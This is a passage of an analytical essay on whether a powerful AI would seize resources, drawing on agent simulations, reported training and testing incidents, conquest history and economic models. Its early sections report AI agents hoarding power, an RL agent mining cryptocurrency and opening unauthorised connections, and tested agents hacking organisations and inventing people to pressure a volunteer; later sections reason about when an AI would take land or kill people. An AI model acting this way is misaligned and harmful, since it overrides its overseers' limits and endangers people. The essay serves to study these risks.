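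Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B almost never drew power from the grid. When power was scarce, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B drew from it an average of 31.3 times per simulation, and a version of DeepSeek's R1 did so 21 times. Five of the eleven models changed their behaviour significantly depending on how much power was available. Hardly any agent gave power to another, although all four could have survived when power was scarce by drawing equal shares from the battery.

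The prompt made survival the goal, so the experiment cannot show that models pursue survival without being told to. The results with plentiful power are harder to explain. Every agent began with enough power to last all 13 turns, yet Qwen still tapped the grid 19.7 times on average. That would bring in 197 units, when the four agents need only 52 in total. Qwen may have been building a reserve, which would fit Bostrom's argument. Or it may have planned badly, or used the grid because the prompt listed it among the few available actions.

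The wording of the prompt mattered a great deal here too. When Mohammadi and Yavari added moral and emotional instructions, Qwen's average fell from 19.7 to 1.8 with plentiful power, but only from 31.3 to 20.8 when power was scarce. They had more success under scarcity with a system that told an agent after each tap that it felt guilty. This cut the average to 6.9, and to 3.9 when the agent also kept a memory of its guilt.

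Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and much more capable ones have since replaced them. The simulations are also weak evidence about whether a model would take energy to increase its capability, because no agent in either study could use energy to think faster. Masumori and Ikegami's agents could reproduce, which added another agent running the same model, but this required 150 units of energy. The two agents in the scarcity trials had only 40 units between them, so neither could have gained enough energy to reproduce by killing the other.

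### Real compute taken during training

The clearest real case comes from Alibaba, where researchers used reinforcement learning to train an agent called ROME to write and run software. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes how Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers, including traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The researchers first suspected a faulty setting or an outside intruder. But the violations kept returning, and their times matched episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The agent's logs showed that it had started the activity itself.

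The agent used some of the graphics processors meant for its training to mine cryptocurrency. In another instance, it opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer. It was not prompted to take either action, and neither was necessary for its assigned tasks.

ROME took a physical input, compute, and used it to make money by mining cryptocurrency. This reverses the sequence in which an AI gets money first and then rents chips. Processors that were mining could not be used for training, and Alibaba also faced higher costs and possible legal trouble. But the researchers did not report how much compute was involved or explain where any coins would have gone. If the agent had no account that it could spend from later, the mining would not have made it richer.

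The Alibaba researchers call these events "instrumental side effects" of reinforcement learning. The phrase combines two explanations. An instrumental action helps the agent reach some goal, and mining did nothing for the programming tasks. The agent would have needed a further goal for which money was useful, and the researchers reported no evidence of one. The mining may instead have been a side effect that served no goal. Models learn about mining from text on the internet, and an agent that tries many different commands during training will sometimes run harmful ones. The violations occurred intermittently, with no clear pattern over time. If training had been rewarding them, they would probably have become more frequent.

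A training flaw therefore seems more likely than a plan to get rich. The evidence is inconclusive, partly because, as Sienicki and Sienicki point out, a system trained with rewards may not try to maximise them afterwards. Evidence of a plan would be stronger if the agent had hidden the coins, bought computer time with them, or mined more when it had something to buy. The Alibaba team responded by building training examples in which an agent encounters a security trap during ordinary work and takes the safe course.

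Other developers have also had trouble with agents during training. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026), a paper on the system DeepSeek uses to train and test its agents, describes agents that undermined their tasks or disrupted the computers they ran on. An agent can do either without trying to obtain more compute.

Sometimes a person is behind the unauthorised use. *Beyond Direct Access* (2026) tested whether attackers could use other people's processors, servers and paid services through AI agents. The agents spent these resources on the attacker's aims in 70 to 90 per cent of attempts, depending on the model. Attempts to get the agents to hand the resources over to the attacker had success rates 62 to 84 percentage points lower. An extra check on who was asking, and for what, reduced the success rate on one agent system from 84 to 24 per cent. An investigator who finds an AI misusing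 a company's chips would therefore have to rule out an attacker before concluding that the AI wanted the chips for itself.

### Breaking rules to finish a task

The most serious incidents of 2026 involved agents that broke rules to complete an assigned task. In July, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, which had internet access and some of their safety filters switched off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations across 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent invented several people and used them to press a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project, but the volunteer refused.

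None of the main behaviours AISI described was an attempt to get chips, electricity or money. The agents sought things that might help with the challenge, mostly accounts and other people's cooperation. One agent left accounts and materials for others working on the same problem, and later agents found and used them. This is a kind of resource acquisition, but it was narrow and served a goal that people had set. AISI concluded that the agents were trying to complete the task. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt had led them to believe that no permitted solution existed. This cannot fully explain the rule-breaking, because agents also broke the rules in runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI could not tell to what extent the agents believed they were in a fictional test.

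After OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked another company, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 evaluation runs and found three incidents in which its own models had broken into outside organisations, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. Anthropic said that Claude did not copy itself out of the test environment or deliberately try to escape in any of them. A model that copied itself onto other people's computers would be making a much clearer attempt to get compute.

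Three incidents in 141,000 runs is a low rate, but the review looked for models that had reached the internet from test environments that should have been sealed. It could easily have missed an agent that misused the chips it was already running on, as ROME did.

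## When have human conquerors kept the conquered alive, and when have they not?

In the simulation modelled on Sugarscape, an agent that killed its neighbour got the neighbour's energy and lost little by the death. Human conquerors often lose more, because killing a farmer yields one harvest, while sparing him lets the conqueror tax every later one. Conquerors have therefore tended to keep people alive when they wanted what those people produced, and have been far more dangerous to people who merely lived on something they wanted. Both tendencies have exceptions, some of them very large.

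### Why a bandit might settle down

The economist Mancur Olson's *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993) begins with a puzzle about China in the 1920s, when warlords ruled much of the country. The warlords taxed people heavily and kept much of the money. Yet most people in the territory of one warlord, Feng Yu-hsiang, apparently much preferred him to the roving bandits he fought, who robbed them and soon left.

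In Olson's explanation, a *roving bandit* takes everything he can carry, because the next bandit will take whatever he leaves. People who expect to be robbed this way produce little, so there is soon little to steal. A *stationary bandit* holds a territory and keeps other thieves out. He gets more in the long run by taking only part of what his subjects produce, since they then have a reason to keep producing. He also has a reason to forbid murder, because it reduces the number of people he can tax. Olson called a ruler's stake in his subjects' output an *encompassing interest*, and compared such a ruler to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle.

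The size of the stake determines how much the ruler will spend on his subjects. Suppose he collects a share *t* of national income *Y* and spends an amount *G* on roads and policing. He stops spending when

t × dY/dG = 1

which means that his last dollar of spending adds 1/*t* dollars to national income. If his share is one third, he will pay for a road that adds four dollars to national income for each dollar it costs, but not for one that adds two. The same share limits his taxes. He raises them until the last dollar he collects shrinks national income by three dollars, because he then loses a dollar of tax on the missing income. His subjects are better off than they would be among roving bandits, but he still takes as much as he can get.

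A ruler's restraint also depends on how long he expects to rule. Suppose a mill is worth 1,000 silver coins and pays 50 a year in tax. A ruler who expects ten more years in power would collect 500 in tax, ignoring interest, so he gains by seizing the mill now. He may promise not to, but the mill's owner knows that no court in the country can enforce the promise, and may not repair the mill. A ruler with no reason to care about the future behaves like a roving bandit.

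The economist Tyler Cowen objected in *Are stationary bandits better?* (Marginal Revolution, 2006) that much of this argument assumes a ruler who acts like a profit-maximising business, and offered Stalin and Mao as counterexamples. Both had settled in to rule for life. The Soviet government kept collecting grain in 1932 and 1933 while millions of people starved, many of them the farmers who grew it. The Chinese famine that began in 1959 killed tens of millions. Olson did allow for rulers who wanted expensive things such as military power and prestige, but he expected them to fund these by keeping their subjects productive. A ruler in a hurry to industrialise may instead let many farmers die.

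### What a tax collector can carry away

Even a patient ruler needs something to tax, and some valuable things are hard to take. According to a theory dating back to Adam Smith, farmers produced more food than they needed, and this surplus fed the first kings, soldiers and officials. Mayshar, Moav and Pascali (2021) argue in *The Origin of the State* that the kind of food mattered more than the amount.

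Farmers harvest wheat and rice in a short season and must store the grain for the rest of the year. A tax collector therefore knows when to come, and the grain he takes will survive the journey to a distant capital. Cassava, a starchy root, is harder to tax because farmers can dig it up at any time of year, it rots soon after harvest, and most of its weight is water. So even a village with plenty of cassava can offer a ruler very little he can use.

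To test this, Mayshar and colleagues used a database of 1,248 societies from before industrialisation. It grades political organisation on a five-level scale, from no authority above the local community up to large states. A direct comparison of cereal growers with everyone else could mislead, because a state might make its farmers grow cereals. So the researchers estimated from climate data how many more calories a hectare of cereals could produce in each place than a hectare of roots or tubers. Wherever this advantage was one standard deviation larger, a society was about 20 per cent more likely to rely on cereals. They then used only the differences in crops that climate predicted to estimate α₁ in this equation:

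hierarchy = α₁ × (relies mainly on cereals) + α₂ × (productivity of the land) + other factors

Relying on cereals raised a society by more than one level of hierarchy, for example from a large chiefdom to a state. More productive land made no significant difference when cereals were controlled for. Societies that grew roots and tubers had about as much hierarchy as societies that did not farm.

The method works only if the climate advantage of cereals affects politics through the choice of crop alone. Roots and tubers grow mostly in the tropics, where disease might also have held states back. Mayshar and colleagues adjusted for many such differences but acknowledge they may have missed some. Most of the records also date from the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, thousands of years after the first states. Other data give similar results, including a history of 159 present-day countries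 that covers the period after 1492, when new crops crossed the Atlantic and changed what farmers could grow. The evidence about taxes themselves is thinner because it covers only 56 societies. Grain might have encouraged hierarchy in other ways, perhaps because somebody has to manage a shared granary.

Their argument also implies that a ruler's interest in his farmers doesn't protect any particular farmer. Suppose a ruler takes grain from a village that grows just enough to live on. Some villagers starve, which leaves more land for each survivor. The survivors grow more per person, until the harvest covers both their own needs and the tax. The ruler ends up with a steady income from a smaller village, unless his protection against bandits makes up for what he takes.

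### Does it pay to conquer a factory?

A factory is harder to exploit than a granary because it needs willing and skilled workers every day. Liberman (1996), in *Does Conquest Pay?*, nevertheless concluded that an invader can profit from ruling an industrial society if it is ruthless enough to crush opposition and make people cooperate. His cases included the German occupations in both world wars, the Japanese empire and Soviet control of Eastern Europe. He disagreed with the many scholars of international relations who had come to believe that conquering a modern country could no longer be profitable, since a nationalistic population would strike, sabotage machines and support guerrillas. He left out the cost of the war itself and any sanctions that other countries might impose.

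Occupied France is good evidence for his view. Germany charged the French government for the cost of the occupation, at 300 million francs a day from May 1941 and 500 million after German troops moved into the rest of France. According to the economic historian Kim Oosterlinck (2023), these charges came to 19.5 to 55.5 per cent of national income, depending on the year. The Germans spent part of the money on French goods, including goods from the black market. Oosterlinck quotes an earlier writer as saying that the Germans always paid properly, but with money they had stolen from the French. According to a summary in The Wilson Quarterly (2008), a study he wrote with Filippo Occhino and Eugene White concludes that this was probably about as much as a conqueror can extract while leaving a state intact. By comparison, Germany took about eight years after the First World War to pay reparations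 worth 83 per cent of one year's income.

Brooks (1999), in *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest*, accepted that resistance is not inevitable but doubted the rest of Liberman's argument. Liberman could study only countries that had lost, and a country that is easy to defeat may also be easy to exploit. Nobody knows what Germany could have extracted from Britain. The one case from after the Second World War, the Soviet empire, also looks like a bad investment. The Soviet Union took a great deal from East Germany at first, but one estimate put the cost of its whole empire at up to 3 per cent of national income in 1980, nearly two thirds of it spent in Eastern Europe. In 1988 the Soviet premier was shocked by a report that put the subsidy to those allies at $17 billion a year.

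Brooks then gave reasons to think that the richest economies had become less profitable to seize even if nobody resists. An invader that captures a factory making car transmissions may need engines from a second country and body panels from a third. Foreign buyers will look for other suppliers because they expect war damage, sanctions or confiscation. Engineers are harder to supervise than labourers digging, because a foreman can't easily tell whether an engineer is idle or thinking about a hard problem. Skilled people may flee, and machines are worth less without the workers who know how to run them. Money can leave even faster. When Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, its forces searched bank computers in the capital and found that the deposits had already gone abroad electronically.

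None of these arguments is decisive on its own, as Brooks said himself, and they are mostly deductions about what a conqueror would find. They apply well to the chip industry, whose machines, materials and expertise are spread over many countries, but much less to an oil field. In *Crude Calculations*, Coe and Markowitz (2021) point out that existing theories cannot explain why powerful countries no longer conquer places with easily extracted wealth. They argue that a more productive country needs fewer people and machines to win a war, but gives up more by taking each of them away from ordinary work. The loss outweighs the saving because investment in innovation since at least 1950 has gone mainly to civilian uses. They estimated that seizing the Persian Gulf's oil and gas would generally lose money for today's most productive states. This restraint comes from what the conqueror could be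 doing at home and does not depend on the people who live near the oil.

### When the conqueror wanted the land

A rancher protects his cattle as long as he wants to raise cattle. If he decides to grow wheat instead, the herd is in his way. Settlers have often seen the people already living on the land as a similar obstacle.

By the end of the 1820s, the Cherokee of the south-eastern United States had farms, a written constitution and a newspaper. A ruler who wanted taxes would have had good reason to keep them as subjects, but the state of Georgia wanted their land and wanted them gone. In 1832 it held lotteries to hand out Cherokee land to its white citizens, including plots where people hoped to find gold. Federal troops forced about 16,000 Cherokee out in 1838, and perhaps 4,000 died in the camps and on the journey west. The new owners did not need Cherokee labour because they worked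 the land themselves or forced enslaved people of African descent to work it.

Across the Americas, introduced diseases probably killed many more native people than settlers did, so the total fall in population is a poor measure of what conquerors intended. The deaths made land easier to take, but they deprived conquerors who wanted workers of the people they had hoped to exploit.

Germany's aims in the Second World War may partly explain why it treated conquered countries differently. It wanted output from France and left a French government in place. In the east it wanted land for German settlers, and the Wilson Quarterly notes that Hitler's plan marked the conquered Slavic states for eradication. But Nazi leaders also ranked Slavs far below the French in their racial theories, so the wish for land cannot explain all of the difference. They murdered Jews in both east and west, including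 skilled workers whom the war industry needed.

The treatment of Soviet prisoners of war shows more directly how the need for labour could affect whether captives lived. By February 1942 about two million of them had died in German captivity, mostly from hunger, cold and disease. The German government had begun to run short of workers, so it started sending more of the survivors to farms, mines and factories. Many died there too, but at a lower rate than in the first winter.

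Conquerors have sometimes killed the conquered despite an economic reason to spare them. When the Herero rose against German rule in South West Africa, now Namibia, in 1904, Governor Theodor Leutwein, who had a stake in the colony's future output, opposed wiping them out, partly because the colony needed them as herdsmen and labourers. But General Lothar von Trotha, who had come to win the war, had taken command of the troops. He ordered them to shoot Herero men and drive the women and children away. Most of the Herero died, many of thirst in the desert.

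### Governments that live on oil and minerals

A government can also live off a resource in its own country. An oil field brings in large sums with few workers, and many of those can be foreigners. Much of this income is *rent*, meaning income that owners receive because what they own is scarce. A government that lives on rent loses less than one that lives on taxes if its people become poorer or leave.

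*Strategic Mass Killings* (Esteban, Morelli and Rohner, 2015) models when a group in a divided country will kill members of a rival group. The killers share resource income with fewer people but lose whatever the dead would have produced, so killing is more tempting when resource rents are large and labour is unproductive. The model also predicts more mass killing in polarised societies and where institutions limit how the winners can divide the rents, presumably because a group that could keep everything would have less to gain from its rivals' deaths. Statistical tests on countries and on ethnic groups confirmed the role of oil, gas and diamonds.

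The events behind such tests are rare. In a 2010 draft, Esteban and colleagues put the number of large-scale mass killings since the Second World War at about fifty. Violence may also make a country depend on oil, because war closes factories and frightens off investors while guarded wells keep pumping. Norway has large oil rents and Botswana large diamond rents, and neither has had a mass killing since it began to receive them.

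A government that doesn't need its people's work has one less reason to treat them well, but it may have other reasons. The monarchies of the Persian Gulf are the clearest examples. In Kuwait and Qatar, foreigners do most of the work, and the rulers could sell oil and gas without their citizens' labour. They still give citizens government jobs, free health care and cheap electricity, partly to keep their loyalty. Many rulers also feel some obligation to their own people.

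### Whose work does the prize need?

In these cases, the best single predictor of whether conquerors kept the conquered alive is whether the prize needed their continued work to keep its value. This is a much better predictor than whether the prize was stored wealth or a physical input. The table adds two cases from the Spanish conquest of the Inca empire in which the two tests give opposite predictions.

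| Prize | Stored wealth or physical input | Needed the victims' further work? | What happened to them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly grain tax | Stored wealth | Yes | Rulers taxed them and kept bandits away |
| Payments from France, 1940–44 | Stored wealth | Yes | Germany left most people at work and charged their government |
| Atahualpa's ransom, 1533 | Stored wealth | No | The Spanish killed him |
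| Silver ore at Potosí | Physical input | Yes | The Spanish forced them to mine it |
| Cherokee farmland | Physical input | No | Troops drove them out |
| Oil in Kuwait and Qatar | Physical input | Very little | Rulers share the income with citizens |

Atahualpa, the Inca ruler, had his subjects fill a room with gold to buy his freedom. Francisco Pizarro's men took the gold and executed him anyway. Once produced, the gold stayed valuable without any further work. The same is true of jewellery or a full granary, so a thief who wants only what people have already stored has no economic reason to keep them alive.

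The Spanish needed miners to extract silver ore from the mountain at Potosí, in present-day Bolivia. From the 1570s they drafted more than ten thousand Andean men a year to work there. The work killed many of them, but the crown wanted their communities to survive because those communities supplied the next year's miners.

People have fought over land and minerals, which are physical inputs, throughout recorded history, so the idea that humans seize wealth while a machine would seize matter describes only part of the human record. The distinction still roughly fits, because much stored wealth comes from continuing human work, while much land is useful to newcomers who bring their own workers.

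The need for labour also protects people less when they are easy to replace. Sugar planters in the Caribbean depended completely on enslaved labour, but while slave ships kept arriving, many found it cheaper to buy new workers than to keep the ones they had alive and healthy.

The need for people's work can disappear while the people, the land and its owners stay the same. Landowners in the Scottish Highlands had long lived on rent from tenant farmers, and had earlier relied on them as soldiers. By the early nineteenth century, sheep brought in more money than tenants did and needed only a few shepherds. The owners could legally remove their tenants, and on the Sutherland estate alone, their agents evicted thousands of people from the inland valleys between about 1807 and 1821 and offered many of them small plots on the coast.

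## Would an AI that wants physical inputs still gain from human work?

A powerful AI would gain from human work until machines could do that work more cheaply. After that, it might stop needing people, as the Highland landowners stopped needing tenants. Some economists think the gains from human work would give even a hostile AI a reason to keep people alive and productive, but their argument is much stronger for things that people make than for ore, land or sunlight.

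### An AI that wants zinc

Henry Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, sets out the fullest version of the argument in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026). He imagines a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than the best humans, that gives human welfare no weight and wants to make as many paperclips as possible. It needs zinc to make them, and people own the zinc. Thompson first assumes a government strong enough to punish the AI, then removes one human advantage after another.

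In the first version, the AI gets a payoff of E if it buys the zinc and S if it steals it and escapes punishment. If the government punishes the theft, the AI loses P. The punishment might be a fine, a limit on its electricity and compute, or the loss of a bond it had posted. Since S > E > −P, the AI would rather steal, but it will buy if it expects punishment. People will punish a theft only when doing so leaves them better off than tolerating it, so the AI could get away with thefts too small to be worth punishing.

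In the second version, the AI is too strong for any government to punish, but equally strong AIs control the neighbouring areas. If it steals everything, people can move some of their zinc production to the area of a rival that takes less. The AI may then prefer to skim, taking little enough that people stay. This protects people only if they can leave and some rival takes less, perhaps because it has less use for zinc.

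### Taxing instead of stealing

In the third version, a single AI rules everywhere and nobody can flee. Thompson treats this AI as the stationary bandit in Olson's theory. It can steal all the zinc, worth S, in the first year. People then have little reason to produce more, so it can steal only a smaller amount, s, in each later year. Or it can collect a tax, T, every year and leave people enough zinc that they keep working. Thompson assumes that S > T > s > E, so this AI never pays for anything.

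Its choice depends on its patience, δ, a number between 0 and 1. An AI with a δ of 0.9 values next year's zinc at nine tenths of this year's, and the following year's at nine tenths of that. A tax collected every year for ever is worth

T + δT + δ²T + … = T / (1 − δ)

Stealing brings in S this year and s in every later year, which is worth

S + δs / (1 − δ)

The AI taxes if the first total is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) and rearranging gives Thompson's condition:

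δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

The right side is the extra zinc the AI gets this year by stealing instead of taxing. The left side is the fall in output that follows the theft, discounted because it comes later.

Suppose that S is 100, T is 60 and s is 5. The AI taxes if δ is at least 40/95, or about 0.42. It would steal only if it were very impatient, valuing 100 units of zinc next year at less than about 42 units now. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be far more patient than that, because it can make backups and has no natural lifespan. He warns that giving AIs short-term goals to make them safer could make a powerful one more likely to steal. A patient AI might commit itself to a fixed tax rate, because people would produce more if they trusted the limit.

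Thompson thinks the same reasoning would apply if the AI enslaved people. A patient owner would provide food, health care and education whenever these raised output enough to be worth providing. But if the AI could build replacements for its workers, it would have the same reason to neglect the workers as the Caribbean sugar planters had.

### When the zinc is there whether or not people work

An AI has a reason to tax only if later thefts bring in less than the tax would. Thompson gives two reasons why they might: people who have lost everything have less incentive to work, and theft may destroy workers and equipment. Both reasons assume that zinc comes from human work. Thompson doesn't calculate what happens when an AI can mine for itself, but his condition implies that the AI loses little future zinc by seizing the mine if the ore is still in the ground afterward and its own machines can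 dig it up.

We can represent this case by raising s from 5 to 95. The AI would then tax only if δ were at least 40/5, or 8, which is impossible because δ is always below 1. The table shows how the required patience changes with s when S is 100 and T is 60.

| Zinc from each later theft (s) | Patience needed for taxing to pay |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.42 |
| 40 | 0.67 |
| 55 | 0.89 |
| 60 or more | No δ below 1 is enough |

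So Thompson's result depends on s being below T. When s is above T, patience makes theft more attractive. For an AI with a δ of 0.9, the tax is worth 600 units in total, while stealing is worth 145 if s is 5 and 955 if s is 95.

Whether s is above T depends on how much of the mine's yield human miners and machines would each use. Suppose the mine yields 100 units a year whoever works it. Human miners must keep 40 of these to live on and to have a reason to work, while machines would use 5. The AI could collect 60 in tax or 95 by mining for itself. It would have a lasting reason to keep the miners only if the machines used more than 40 units a year. A real deposit runs out eventually, but keeping the miners would not add ore to it. Sunlight is a clearer case, because the same amount falls on a field every year whether or not a farmer lives there.

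Even when human miners are cheaper, the condition compares only two plans, taxing forever and stealing from the start. An AI could instead tax people for ten years while it built mining machines, then take the mine. A more patient AI could still choose this plan, because most of the gain comes after the machines are ready.

Fleeing to a rival AI would also give people much less protection. They could take their skills and some of their equipment, but not the ore. An AI that wanted only the ore might be glad to see them go, as Georgia was when the Cherokee left. Punishment could still protect them, because a government that can cut off an AI's electricity can deter it from seizing a mine, just as it can deter it from stealing refined zinc.

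### Refusing to work in advance

Thompson's last version gives the AI only one chance to take anything, so it has no reason to preserve next year's output. This might happen if many AIs weakly control the same territory. Thompson borrows a solution from the economist Peter Leeson's work on bandits in precolonial west central Africa. People produce only enough zinc for their own needs, so there is almost nothing to steal. If the AI wants more, it must pay first and collect the zinc later.

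The AI gets I if it ignores people and looks for zinc elsewhere. A purchase is worth E, but it has to wait for delivery, so it values the purchase at only βE, where β measures its patience over the wait. It pays in advance if

β ≥ I / E

If E is 50 and I is 40, for example, β would have to be at least 0.8. A less patient AI would leave people at subsistence. If people took the payment and delivered nothing, the AI would take what little they had, so in this model they keep their promise.

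This solution also fails when the AI wants ore in the ground. Thompson assumes that robbing people who have produced almost nothing is worth less to the AI than ignoring them. But an unmined deposit can be worth stealing however little its owners have dug up, because the ore is still there when miners refuse to work. If taking it were worth 95 to the AI, theft would be better than either ignoring the owners or 50 units' worth of trade with them.

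Thompson briefly discusses an AI that is self-sufficient and indifferent to what people own. He says it would have little reason to steal, though it might harm people as a side effect, and he suggests that they could pay it to stop. But if the AI wanted nothing they had, they would seem to have no way to pay it. He also leaves out an AI that needs no human labour but wants land that people own. Such an AI would have a reason to steal the land and no economic reason to look after its owners.

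### Comparative advantage

Thompson thinks human labour would still be worth something to an AI that was better at every job. He bases this on comparative advantage, a principle usually credited to the nineteenth-century economist David Ricardo. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks comparative advantage will not save us, gives one of the clearest examples of it in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. He imagines two countries that make hot dogs and buns, where each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

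| | Hours to make 10 hot dogs | Hours to make 15 buns | Total hours without trade | Total hours with trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 | 4 | 26 | 25 |
| Sylvania | 10 | 10 | 50 | 45 |

Freedonia is better at making both hot dogs and buns. But in the six hours it takes to make ten hot dogs, it could make 22.5 buns, while Sylvania gives up only 15 buns to make ten hot dogs. Sylvania therefore has a comparative advantage in hot dogs. If Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs and Freedonia makes 15 hot dogs and 60 buns, they can trade 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs for 30 of Freedonia's buns. Each then has 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, and has worked fewer hours than it would have without trade.

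An AI might be better than people at mining zinc but gain more by using its computers to design tiny machines or plan interstellar travel. Thompson argues that it would then leave the mining to people, who have less valuable things to do with their time.

This gives the AI a reason to want human labour, but not to pay for it. The forum post *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* points out that Ricardo compared trade with self-sufficiency. In his example, England needed 220 hours to make one unit each of cloth and wine on its own, Portugal needed 170, and either could have refused to trade. A dictator of England who had conquered Portugal would still have wanted each country to do the work it was relatively better at, but the Portuguese might have been worse off than if he had left them alone. This objection doesn't refute Thompson's model of taxation, because the AI in that model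 already takes zinc without paying for it.

Yudkowsky's own objection is more serious for Thompson. The arithmetic counts hours of work and assumes the workers will go on existing. It leaves out the land they live on and the food they eat. An AI deciding whether to keep people would have to weigh the value of their work against everything else it could do with those resources.

### What else the same resources could produce

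*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*, another forum post, illustrates this with hamburgers and cat videos. A person needs 10,000 joules to make either one. An AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. If the person makes one video and trades it to the AI for two hamburgers, he gets the hamburgers for 10,000 joules instead of 20,000, and the AI gets the video for 10 joules instead of 20. Both gain, but the AI could make 500 videos if it seized the 10,000 joules the person spent on his.

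The post concludes that the AI would try to seize the energy even with a one in 50,000 chance of success. That threshold seems too low given the post's own figures. Trade saves the AI 10 joules per video and seizure brings in 10,000, so if the AI would lose only the trade by failing, it would need about a one in 1,000 chance. It would want much better odds if people might respond by switching it off.

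These numbers are invented. Judging by real ones, a person's own energy seems hardly worth taking at present. Yudkowsky notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts. A machine needs about 400 watts to do as much computing as one brain, based on Binder's figures for a current server and Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computing power.

The land that feeds a person is worth much more to an AI. Farmers use roughly a fifth of a hectare of cropland for each person alive. Sunlight at ground level averages about 185 watts per square metre worldwide over day and night, which is more than Benson-Tilsen and Soares's rough estimate assumes. About 370 kilowatts therefore falls on that land. Solar panels that turned a fifth of this into electricity would supply about 74 kilowatts, enough to run the equivalent of 185 brains. Carlsmith's estimate of the computing power needed to match a brain is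 so uncertain that the true number could be anywhere from about two to nearly twenty thousand. An AI would also need the panels, the chips and software as capable as a brain. If it had all of these but was short of land, a person's work would have to be very valuable to justify using that land to feed them.

*AGI & War* applies this reasoning to conquest. It responds to the economist Garett Jones, who had suggested that powerful countries' restraint towards weak ones is evidence against AI catastrophe. The United States could perhaps conquer Mexico, but it gains more by trading, because most of what Mexico produces comes from the work of Mexicans, who would be hard to control. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any work a person can, would make human work cheap and natural resources relatively expensive. People would live mainly on income from property, which is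 much easier to steal than labour. The United States could then kill everyone in Mexico, run its own AIs there, and have as good a trading partner as before while owning all the land and minerals.

The argument is right about what the victim's labour contributes to peace, but it omits other reasons for restraint. One, which Coe and Markowitz gave for leaving the Persian Gulf's oil alone, is that a conqueror's forces could produce more at home. An AI might likewise gain more by building solar panels in an empty desert than by fighting for a populated valley, at least until it had used up the desert.

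### How long human work might stay worth its keep

People's work is most likely to protect them while the amount of AI is limited by something people don't need. The economist Noah Smith gives an example in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2026). Suppose that an AI using a certain amount of compute can do $1,000 worth of medical work in an hour, and a human doctor can do $200 worth. If the same compute could do $2,000 worth of engineering, it makes sense to use the AI for engineering and let the human see the patient, because compute is scarce and the doctor uses none. Energy and land are different, because people need them too. Smith writes that if it were easy to turn more energy into more compute, it could make economic sense to starve people to run more AI.

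Replacing human workers with machines is slow and expensive for now. Binder's calculations suggest that the main limit on AI in an economy run by machines would become energy, which people also need. Human work would therefore protect people most in the early years, and less as automated industry grew.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models what people would earn once AI could do every job. The answer is not zero, because compute used to replace a worker cannot do anything else at the same time. A worker's wage approaches the value of the compute needed to replace him. If it took ten chips that rent for $2 an hour each to replace an accountant, for example, he could earn at most $20 an hour. In general, the most a person with skill *s* can earn in the long run is

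W(s) = A × CEU(s)

Here *A* is the value of one unit of compute, and CEU(s) is the number of units needed to do the most compute-intensive job open to that person. An AI that owned all the compute would gain about the same amount from the person's work, before subtracting the cost of keeping them alive.

In this model, AI eventually does some of every job that the economy needs to keep growing. The amount of compute keeps growing and the number of workers does not, so if people alone did an essential job, they would soon limit growth in the rest of the economy. Comparative advantage does not guarantee that people would keep any of these jobs for themselves. Restrepo points out that Ricardo's own theory allows a large country to make both goods when its trading partner is small. People alone might still do work that growth does not depend on, such as hospitality and live performance, but an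 AI indifferent to humans would probably have no use for either.

Total compute gives a rough idea of how long this might take. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) puts the world's AI compute at about 10²² operations a second in 2025. Restrepo assumes that a brain performs between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁸ operations a second, so eight billion brains would have between 800 and 800,000 times the computing power of all AI chips. If the supply of chips doubled every year, it would match the brains' total in roughly 10 to 20 years. Better algorithms could shorten this considerably, and many jobs need far less than a whole brain's computing power.

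Physical work may stay human for longer. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* is named partly for the observation that things people find easy, such as walking and handling objects, can be harder for computers than mathematics. If essential physical jobs need enough compute, people could keep doing them for a long time. Robots are also scarce. Even Denain and Rivière's most optimistic figure for the end of 2030, 10 million humanoids a year, is small compared with the world's more than three billion workers. But if output then doubled every year, factories would make a billion robots a year by about 2037.

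People could also lose work that they still do better than machines. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) shows that it can be cheaper to have an AI do several steps in a row and check only the final result than to stop partway for a person to do one of them. Whether a person keeps a step then depends partly on how well AI does the steps before and after it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) expects people to keep an advantage in checking AI's work, deciding what it should aim for and handling situations where nobody can estimate the odds, though it calls the last of these "strictly provisional". An AI with its own goals would not need people to choose its aims, but it might still want them to check its work.

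Restrepo is more optimistic about people's incomes than about their importance. He proves that if compute and labour are the only scarce inputs, workers as a group earn at least as much as they did before AGI, because they could always set up an area without AI and produce as they did before. He acknowledges that the proof fails if land or energy is scarce, since the area without AI would have to compete for them. He expects AI to increase the supply of both, and says people would gain as owners of land anyway. His model assumes that everyone respects property rights, so it does not cover the case where an AI is free to take the land.

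An AI that needs human work may not need everyone's. It might depend completely on a few million technicians who maintain chip factories and power stations, and gain nothing from the other eight billion people. Comparative advantage does not guarantee a job for everyone who wants one, as the forum post *on comparative advantage and agi* observes, or that a job will pay enough to live on.

### Would an AI trade with people if people don't trade with ants?

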